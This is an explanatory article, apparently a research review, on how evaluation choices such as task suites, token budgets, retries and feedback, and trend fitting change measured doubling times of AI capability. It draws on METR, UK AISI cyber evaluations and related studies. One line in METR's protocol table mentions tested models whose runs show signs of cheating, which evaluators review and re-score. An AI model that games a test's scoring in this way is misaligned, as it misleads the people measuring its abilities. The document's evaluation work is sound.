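# How evaluation protocols change measured trends in AI progress

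## How a growth rate is measured, and when a test choice changes it

Researchers estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the results against the models' release dates. The slope of the resulting line is the growth rate, often expressed as a doubling time, which is how long the best models' result takes to double. An evaluation protocol is everything about a test except the model being tested: the tasks, the limits on each attempt, the software that runs the model, the scoring rule and the statistical method used to fit a line to the scores. Two teams that test the same models under different protocols can get different growth rates.

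The best-known growth rate of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America report on the latest version of METR's chart, gives the doubling time as four months. Progress may well have sped up in between, but METR also changed its tasks in that time, and changing the tasks can change the measured doubling time even if the models stay the same.

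### From attempts to a time horizon

METR compares models on a fixed set of tasks called a task suite, which had 170 tasks in 2025. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR times skilled contractors on most of the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times from successful attempts and uses it as the task's human completion time.

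AI models then attempt the same tasks. A language model on its own only produces text, so METR puts it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. METR records each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already scored as pass or fail. For the others, a run counts as a success if it reaches a score that represents human performance. The result is a table of ones and zeros, each for one model's run on one task of known length.

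Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the decline for each model with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success on a task with human completion time t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which it has a fitted 50% chance of success. The steepness β determines how quickly p falls as t increases. For each model, a fitting program finds the h and β that best match the ones and zeros.

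METR corrects two common misreadings of time horizons on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its estimates. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

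An even chance is a low bar for most practical purposes, and the same curve yields the horizon at any other success threshold. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t), and solving for t gives

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.8 the bracket equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times longer, which makes β roughly 0.8. These two numbers determine the rest of the curve, which gives about an 86% chance of success on a fifteen-minute task, 39% on a four-hour task, and a 90% horizon of nine minutes. The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm. This calculation uses the natural logarithm, and in base 2 the same steepness would give a β a little under 0.6.

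A time horizon can be defined without assuming a logistic curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the q-time horizon as the task length at which a model's average success, over a stated distribution of tasks, equals q. This works with any curve that falls as tasks get longer, including the half-life curve that Toby Ord considers in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Because success is averaged over a distribution of tasks, a model's horizon is always relative to that distribution.

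### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against release date, with one point per model, and draw the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this chart, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues did this for 12 frontier models, those at or near the best measured performance when they came out. The horizon rose from two seconds for the earliest model, GPT-2, to 110 minutes for the latest, o3. This is a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240.

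Release dates are used only in this last step. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, each success curve is fitted without them, so the way the horizons are calculated does not force exponential growth.

Other trends track a different quantity. A combined benchmark index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, merges scores from many tests into a single scale of ability that has no natural unit such as hours. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures what developers put into a model, not how well the model performs.

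### What evaluators have to decide

Evaluators have to make decisions at each link in the chain. The table lists the main ones, with METR's practice for the version of its measurements introduced in January 2026 (METR, 2026). Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and a token budget is the most tokens it may process in one attempt before the evaluator stops it.

| Decision | METR's practice |
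|---|---|
| Tasks | 228 tasks, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Task length | Geometric mean of successful human attempts; an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks |
| Scaffold | METR picks one for each model after trials on a small development set |
| Token budget and time limit | A cap on every run, and a check afterwards that the token budget was sufficient |
| Attempts | Six independent runs per task, with no credit for the best of the six |
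| Scoring | Automatic, but people review runs that show signs of cheating and may re-score them |
| Success threshold | 50% and 80% |
| Curve and weights | One logistic curve per model; tasks from large families of similar tasks weigh less |
| Models | Public models, as far as METR's capacity allows; the trend uses those at the frontier |
| Trend | A straight line through log horizons, starting in 2019 or later |

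The choices in the bottom rows can change a growth rate as much as any of those above them. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because this suite has too few tasks of that length. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, therefore excludes every model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours, then fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023. The exclusion is prudent, but it removes recent models because they scored high, so the line comes out too flat if weaker models of the same age stay in. The paper's uncertainty bands, which come from resampling the models 10,000 times, do not account for this bias. They reflect variation among the remaining models and, as the paper acknowledges, leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

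METR has since tried to raise the ceiling with a new task suite, which also changes the protocol. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work.

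### Level effects and slope effects

A protocol that makes every model look half as capable as it is would be a poor guide to any one model and a perfectly good guide to the growth rate. To see when that holds, write

measured log horizon = true log horizon + b

where b is the protocol's error for a given model. With logarithms to base 2, b counts doublings: b = −1 means that the measured horizon is half the true one, and b = 1 that it is twice as long.

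The least-squares slope of any quantity on release date is its covariance with date divided by the variance of date. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and variance measures how widely the dates spread. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the formula splits in two:

fitted slope = true slope + cov(b, date)/var(date)

If b is the same for every model, its covariance with date is zero and the slope does not change. The protocol then has a level effect, meaning it multiplies every horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time. If b tends to rise or fall with release date, the second term is not zero and the protocol has a slope effect.

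Suppose three hypothetical models come out a year apart, with true horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. The horizon doubles every six months, which is a slope of two doublings a year. Three protocols measure these models. The first halves every horizon. The second measures the oldest model accurately but increasingly underestimates newer ones, as a tight token budget might if only the newer models benefit from more tokens. The third underestimates the oldest model and measures the newest accurately.

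| Release | True horizon | Constant b (−1, −1, −1) | Falling b (0, −½, −1) | Rising b (−1, −½, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1 h | 30 min | 1 h | 30 min |
| Month 12 | 4 h | 2 h | 2 h 50 min | 2 h 50 min |
| Month 24 | 16 h | 8 h | 8 h | 16 h |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 4.8 months |

The formula reproduces the last row. Measured in years, the dates 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 2/3, and their covariance with the falling b is −1/3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a change in slope of −1/2, from 2 doublings a year to 1.5, so the doubling time is 12/1.5 = 8 months. With the rising b, the slope increases by 1/2 instead.

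The newest model scores eight hours under both constant b and falling b, so the current frontier alone does not distinguish the two protocols. Their forecasts, however, differ a great deal. The true line reaches a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, 20 months after the newest model. The forecast is 26 months with constant b and 35 with falling b. The error from constant b is six months for any milestone, but the error from falling b grows with the milestone's distance, from nearly 15 months at 167 hours to 22 months at 2,000 hours, a work-year.

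A protocol can treat models unequally without changing the slope. If only the middle model of the three lost half its horizon, the covariance would be zero and the doubling time would stay at six months, though the points would no longer lie on a line. Errors unrelated to date also cancel on average, but in a small sample they may correlate with date by chance. Samples in this field are small. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in the faster trend they saw among them.

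Some protocol choices act almost like a constant b. Moving from a 50% to an 80% success threshold multiplies each horizon by (1/4)^(1/β), which is the same factor for all models if they share the same β. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the doubling times were nearly the same, at 204 and 207 days respectively. Chance variation in which tasks are chosen has a similar effect, since a batch of unusually hard tasks lowers all the models' horizons together. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. The uncertainty for one model can be very large. On METR's first suite, the 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in the human completion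 times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation.

The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues gives an example of a slope effect from a different set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems from open-source projects. Annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer already somewhat familiar with the code. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They also found that the annotators' estimates fell short of their contractors' times most on the easiest problems. Weak models succeed mainly on easy problems, so the understated lengths lower their horizons more than those of stronger models. This corresponds to the rising b in the table, which shortens the doubling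 time.

Annotation error may not account for the whole gap. A doubling time of 143 days is about 2.6 doublings a year, and one of 70 days is about 5.2. To explain the difference, annotation error alone would have to make b rise by about 2.7 doublings a year, a more than sixfold distortion between models released twelve months apart. That seems too large an effect, and Kwa and colleagues offer the annotations only as a possible cause.

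### True under which protocol?

Nobody has observed the "true" horizon in the equation above, because every measurement uses some particular set of tasks, budget and scaffold. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) describes this problem for ordinary benchmark scores. It models a score as the sum of the model's true performance, separate terms for the phrasing of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context, and random noise. It then proves that, with the usual way of collecting questions, the data cannot separate true performance from the effect of phrasing. Adding any constant to true performance and subtracting it from the phrasing term leaves every observable result unchanged.

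A benchmark's wording also affects scores. In 38 of 56 comparisons on small open models, Jo and Wilson found a systematic gap, of up to 15 percentage points, between the score on the original wording and the average score over rewordings. The direction of the gap followed no pattern from model to model.

Their argument also applies to growth rates. If a steady yearly drift is added to the true log horizons and subtracted from b, the measured horizons stay the same. Data from one protocol therefore cannot show whether its slope is biased, no matter how much data there is. "True" has to mean "under a stated reference protocol", so that b is the difference between two measurements that could actually be made. The choice of reference depends on the question. For example, a protocol with an unlimited budget is of little use as a reference for a company that will run a model on a small budget.

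Even with a fixed reference, the horizon is not a natural unit of ability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, where one degree is always the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, a doubling from one hour to two need not be the same improvement as a doubling from ten to twenty, and a growth rate describes the specific measure rather than capability in general.

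Evaluators can run the same models under two protocols and subtract the results. The unknown true horizon cancels out, leaving the difference between the two values of b for each model, which they can plot against release date. METR's re-measurement of January 2026 allows this comparison. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR judged the new suite to be better overall, without calling the old figure an error, and accepted what it called a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

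## Token budgets: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimated time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The larger budget raised the time horizons, and raised them more for newer models than for older ones. As a result, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

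### The estimate at 2.5 million tokens

AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system, for instance by reverse-engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates of how long the rest take. It reports time horizons mainly at 80% success. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

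AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell even before the institute changed the token budget. In November 2025 the estimate was eight months. By February 2026 it was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a useful check on the choice of models, but it can't show whether the budget affects the slope of the trend, because every model in the sample ran under the same cap.

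AISI knew that the cap lowered scores. It kept the cap so that results would be comparable over time, and because without it models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, two models from April 2026 were far above the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks, which each take a person eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

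Earlier tests had already suggested that the cap mattered more for new models than for old ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the security company Irregular, on models from November 2025 or earlier. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. Older models improved somewhat with the extra budget, while newer ones made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

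### The estimate at 50 million tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* applied the larger budget to time horizons. It fitted the success curves to "token-censored" results, in which a run counts as a success at a given budget only if it finished within that many tokens. The doubling times in the table come from a news report on the study, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

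| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| 80% horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Doubling time, models of the past year | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The 60% increase can't be applied to the earlier 4.7-month doubling time for cyber horizons, because the two figures cover different periods. The 4.7 months covers models since late 2024, while the 60% covers only models of the past year, for which the doubling time was already 67 to 91 days at the small budget. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, or 89 days, which is close to the small-budget figure for recent models and about twice the large-budget figure.

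Two changes account for the difference between a doubling time of 4.7 months (143 days) and one of about 45 days at 50 million tokens. At the midpoints of The Decoder's ranges, the change of period shortens the doubling time from 143 days to 79, and the change of budget shortens it further to 45, a factor of 1.8 each time. The second factor is somewhat larger than AISI's "about 60%", so all these figures are approximate. The budget comparison doesn't explain why the first factor is so large. Progress may have sped up, or Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may be an isolated jump. AISI had not decided which when it reported their results.

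The gap at the frontier gives a rough check on the change in slope. A rise from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings. At 79 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 4.6 times a year, and a trend 60% steeper adds another 2.8 doublings a year. At that rate, the gap must have been near zero a year ago, which roughly agrees with AISI's account that extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025. The gap a year ago was probably somewhat larger, since AISI's own tests found gains for older models too.

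The 14-hour figure is the least certain of these numbers. It is longer than any task in the suite AISI described when it reported the 4.7-month estimate, so it appears to come from extending the fitted curve past the data. AISI used a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from taking an extreme shape when a model succeeds at nearly every task, but the choice of penalty then affects where the curve crosses 80%. Even a fairly large error in the 14-hour figure would not eliminate the slope effect. If the newest model's horizon were 10 hours instead, a line from the oldest model to the newest would still be about 50% steeper than at the small budget.

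METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, points out that a model may work differently if it knows its budget in advance, just as a person plans a day's work differently from a week's. Cutting a long run off at 2.5 million tokens may therefore understate what the model would do if it had planned for that budget. METR does not know how large this effect is.

A separate set of tests suggests that the token budget also affects cyber horizons measured outside AISI's suite. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 50% horizons of about three hours for the best models at two million tokens. Raising the budget to ten million tokens more than tripled one model's horizon, from 3.1 hours to 10.5, but a result for one model doesn't show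 how the budget affects the slope of the trend.

### Why a fixed cap flattens the trend

AISI's explanation begins with the number of tokens a task requires. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the cheapest successful run by any model and plotted its token count against the human completion time. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = c · t^a

Here t is the human completion time, c is a constant, and the fitted exponent a is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7.

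Solving for t gives (B/c)^(1/a), the length of the longest task that a model can finish within B tokens. Any run on a longer task fails, however capable the model is. The cap therefore removes the successes that would distinguish a model capable of long tasks, but barely affects a model that would have failed those tasks anyway. Because horizons grow from year to year while the cap stays fixed, the measured horizon falls further below the one a larger budget would show. This is the falling b in the earlier example.

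Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of 16 hours, both measured with ample tokens. That is four doublings in twelve months, or a doubling time of 3.0 months. Now suppose a token cap doesn't affect the older model's result but reduces the newer one's to 6 hours. The measured rise is then log₂ 6, or 2.6 doublings, and the doubling time is 4.6 months. Lifting the cap makes the measured trend 55% steeper without any change to the models.

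The distortion grows if the evaluator keeps the cap. If a third model arrived after another year with an uncapped horizon of 256 hours, and the cap also held it to 6 hours, a line through the three capped results would have a doubling time of 9.3 months. An evaluator who saw only those results would report a sharp slowdown even though growth was steady.

AISI's larger token budget is 20 times the smaller one. Under the power law, it should be enough for tasks 20 times as long if a is 1, or about 70 times as long if a is 0.7. The frontier horizon rose only sevenfold, so something other than tokens, either the models' ability or the length of the available tasks, must have become the main constraint before the budget reached 50 million tokens.

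Results on longer exercises are consistent with this explanation. "The Last Ones" is an AISI cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must attack in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. But tests with a fixed budget still show considerable progress. AISI found that the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

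The power law is only approximate. AISI illustrates it with round numbers, giving thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These numbers rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. With an exponent of at most 1, an hour-long task would use at most 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task. The round numbers therefore can't be used to calculate what a month-long task would need. In coding tasks, the link between task length and token use can be weaker still. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' ratings of how long a task takes and the tokens that agents used, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

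These findings can be reconciled. The coding study compared tasks within a fairly narrow range of lengths and counted every token the agents used, including those used on wasted effort. AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, on tasks ranging from about a minute to many hours. Task length can be a poor predictor of token use on a single task and still determine, on average, which tasks a token cap excludes.

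A more serious complication is that newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, which would make a fixed cap looser for them. If the savings were large enough, the bias would disappear or even reverse. Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks at 2.5 million tokens shows that such savings do occur. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the gains between generations so far mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than to token savings. AISI expects that the relation between task length and token use may shift as models improve.

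### MirrorCode: budgets for weeks of work

If token needs keep growing with task length, tests of week-long work will require budgets far above 50 million. Epoch AI and METR built such a test, *MirrorCode*, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program. The model can run the original but cannot see its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests, some of them hidden. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

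According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks cap spending at between $1 and $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. The MirrorCode paper allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and the public leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run after 4% of the $251, and the run would have counted as a failure. A single 19-day run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600.

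AISI cites MirrorCode as support, noting that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. The newsletter *Import AI* (2026) quotes MirrorCode's developers as saying that the leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. At the launch in June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave the best solve rate as 56%. These percentages of a fixed set of programs do not translate into a doubling time. Models may also have seen the programs' public source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that it did not dominate the results, but could not rule out some effect.

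### More ability or more spending

A generous budget raises the opposite worry, that part of the measured progress comes from higher spending. Ord raised this concern about METR's trend in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. METR aims to let each model run until its performance levels off, whatever the cost, so Ord asked how the "hourly" cost of models was changing. This is the cost of completing a task at a model's 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster, the trend becomes what Ord calls the Formula 1 of AI performance, showing what is possible rather than what is practical.

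Ord read the hourly costs off a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same rate as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence, noting that the chart covered few models, the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date.

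A later analysis on LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, uses METR's run-by-run data to dispute the finding. It argues that Ord's method divides the wrong cost by the horizon. Successes on tasks well beyond a model's 50% horizon pull the fitted horizon upward, so a model reaches its full horizon on Ord's chart only with a budget that covers those much longer tasks. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only when the cap exceeded $10 per task. The post estimates that Ord's method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

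The post then measures the trend with spending capped. It defines a model's "affordable" 50% horizon as the longest task on which the model has at least an even chance of succeeding at no more than a set fraction of the human cost. The calculation multiplies two fitted curves, one for the chance of success at each task length and one for the chance that a success falls within the cap. For models after 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at 1/4 of human cost, capped at 1/32, or not capped at all. Successful runs near a model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share did not rise from one model to the next.

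This is stronger evidence than Ord's on whether spending drives METR's trend, because it calculates the trend under a spending cap. But the costs are estimates from total token counts and list prices, METR used different scaffolds for different models, and the strictest caps exclude some models, which leaves fewer points for fitting the trend line. The successful runs may also have been on tasks that were cheap for their length, which would bias the 3% figure more than the growth rate.

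AISI's runs with the larger budget were also cheap by this standard. In its earlier tests with a 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. A person paid Ord's rate of $120 an hour would cost $1,440 for a 12-hour task, so even the most expensive run cost about 4% as much. For gotree, assuming 40-hour weeks, the figure was between 0.3% and 2.6%. The steeper cyber trend relies on more tokens, but at these prices the runs still cost less than human labor.

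The answer could change for tasks on which models keep improving until they cost as much as people. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) acknowledges that the time horizon does not fully specify a budget, and says this matters little only if performance levels off at well below human cost. For cases where it doesn't, the paper proposes measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human below that amount and less above it.

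METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of improvement, and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000 for the models it tested. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost came from experiments on rented chips, which a token budget leaves out. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar contrast in programming contests with open-ended scores. Expert contestants' results improved more than proportionally with effort, while agents, after an early phase, gained at most a constant amount from each doubling of tokens.

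### Tokens, dollars or a share of human cost

An evaluator can hold spending constant by fixing the number of tokens, the number of dollars or the fraction of human cost. These rules give very different budgets for long tasks. The table compares AISI's smaller budget with a cap of one thirty-second of human cost, the strictest in the LessWrong analysis, assuming $120 per hour of human work and 85 cents per million tokens. The token price comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports a cost of about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

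| Human completion time | Human cost | Cost of 2.5 million tokens, as a share of human cost | Cap at 1/32 of human cost | Tokens this cap buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $2 | 106% | 6 cents | 74,000 |
| 1 hour | $120 | 1.8% | $3.75 | 4.4 million |
| 12 hours | $1,440 | 0.15% | $45 | 53 million |

A fixed token budget is the easiest rule to apply, and it shows what different models achieve with the same amount of text. It gives models ample room on short tasks but restricts them on long ones, so the measured trend flattens once they reach tasks long enough for the limit to matter. Spending still varies by model, since 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download.

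A fixed dollar cap removes those price differences and suits a buyer with a set budget. It too cuts off the longest tasks first, because a 12-hour task gets no more money than a one-minute task. But if falling prices let a dollar buy twice as many tokens next year, the cap in effect doubles, and the measured trend combines better models with cheaper computing.

A budget set at a fixed share of human cost grows in proportion to task length. If the tokens needed also grow in proportion to length, the cap is equally strict at every length. It then shifts the level of the trend but has little effect on its growth rate, which fits the nearly equal doubling times in the LessWrong analysis. If the tokens needed grow as length to the power of 0.7, a 12-hour task needs only about half as large a share as a one-hour task, so the rule would slightly favour newer models. The rule also requires a wage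 and a human completion time for every task, and errors in either change the budget. Token prices affect it just as they affect a fixed dollar cap.

An employer deciding what to automate would naturally set the token budget as a share of human cost. A security agency has to consider attackers who will pay for whatever works, so it should keep raising the budget until that stops producing new successes. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. But a larger budget can reveal new successes only while models still fail some tasks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the institute's most difficult exercise in every completed run.

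## Retries and feedback: one experiment on seven benchmarks

A larger token budget can be used for one long attempt or several short ones. In each attempt, a model may submit one answer or many, and may or may not be told whether they are correct. McFadyen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied these choices while keeping the models and tasks fixed. Larger budgets widened the gap between older and newer models on several benchmarks, while splitting a budget into ten attempts narrowed it.

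### The experiment

The six models came out between May 2025 and March 2026. Three are from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All six ran in the same scaffold on five benchmarks. TerminalBench 2.0 has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has real software engineering problems, FrontierMath has expert-level math problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert questions from many fields. The experiment also used the hard part of HealthBench, which grades replies in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. Each sample had 86 to 100 tasks, except for FrontierMath's, which had 12, so a single problem there is worth 8 percentage points.

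Each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Without feedback, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was right (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. Attempts also ended when the model ran out of tokens or when an AI judge found at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

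An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. This is generous in the condition without feedback, where the model had no signal for which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in that condition, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

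The paper adds earlier AISI data for two cyber benchmarks, with budgets of up to 50 and 100 million tokens. Ten models attempted a set of 71 short tasks, and five attempted The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The only feedback these models received was whether they had completed the task.

### Larger budgets

The table gives average gains in percentage points for the five main benchmarks. The usual budget is what published tests typically allow, or the top of the range where they differ. The last column compares one attempt with ten attempts that share the same total budget.

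| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmission, without / with feedback | Success, one long attempt → ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 / 7.5 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| HLE | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 / 25.2 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 / 12.4 | 65.7% → 72.0% |
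| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 / 16.0 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 / 15.7 | 50.1% → 78.4% |

Scores on three benchmarks barely rise with the larger budget, but on TerminalBench this is mostly because the budget grew by only 37%. That increase raised the score by 1.3 points, and a tenfold increase would raise it by about 9 if each further 37% added as much. The same calculation gives 12 points for FrontierMath, 6 for HLE and only 1 for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's summary of the work uses a starting point of one million tokens instead, and reports that increasing the budget to ten million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Only HealthBench stays flat from any starting point. Its score hardly changed when the budget grew 625-fold, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

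All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short cyber tasks were still improving when they reached the cap. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

Extra tokens raise the measured growth rate if newer models gain more from them. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much each model's success rose per tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks. They compared this slope with release date using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the newer model in every pair has the higher value and −1 if it always has the lower. The correlation was 0.94 on the short cyber tasks and 0.60 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath,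 where the newer model had the steeper slope in 12 of the 15 pairs. It was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. The slope effect that AISI found for cyber horizons therefore seems to extend to command-line work and mathematics, but not to every kind of test.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it. By their fitted estimates for tasks of average difficulty, the share within reach rose from the oldest model to the newest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the short cyber tasks, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also used fewer tokens on some benchmarks. On cyber tasks within reach, the newest needed about a quarter of the output tokens that the oldest did, or 40% counting only tasks that every model could solve. Even so, newer models gained more from a higher cap. AISI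 notes, however, that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Resubmission and feedback

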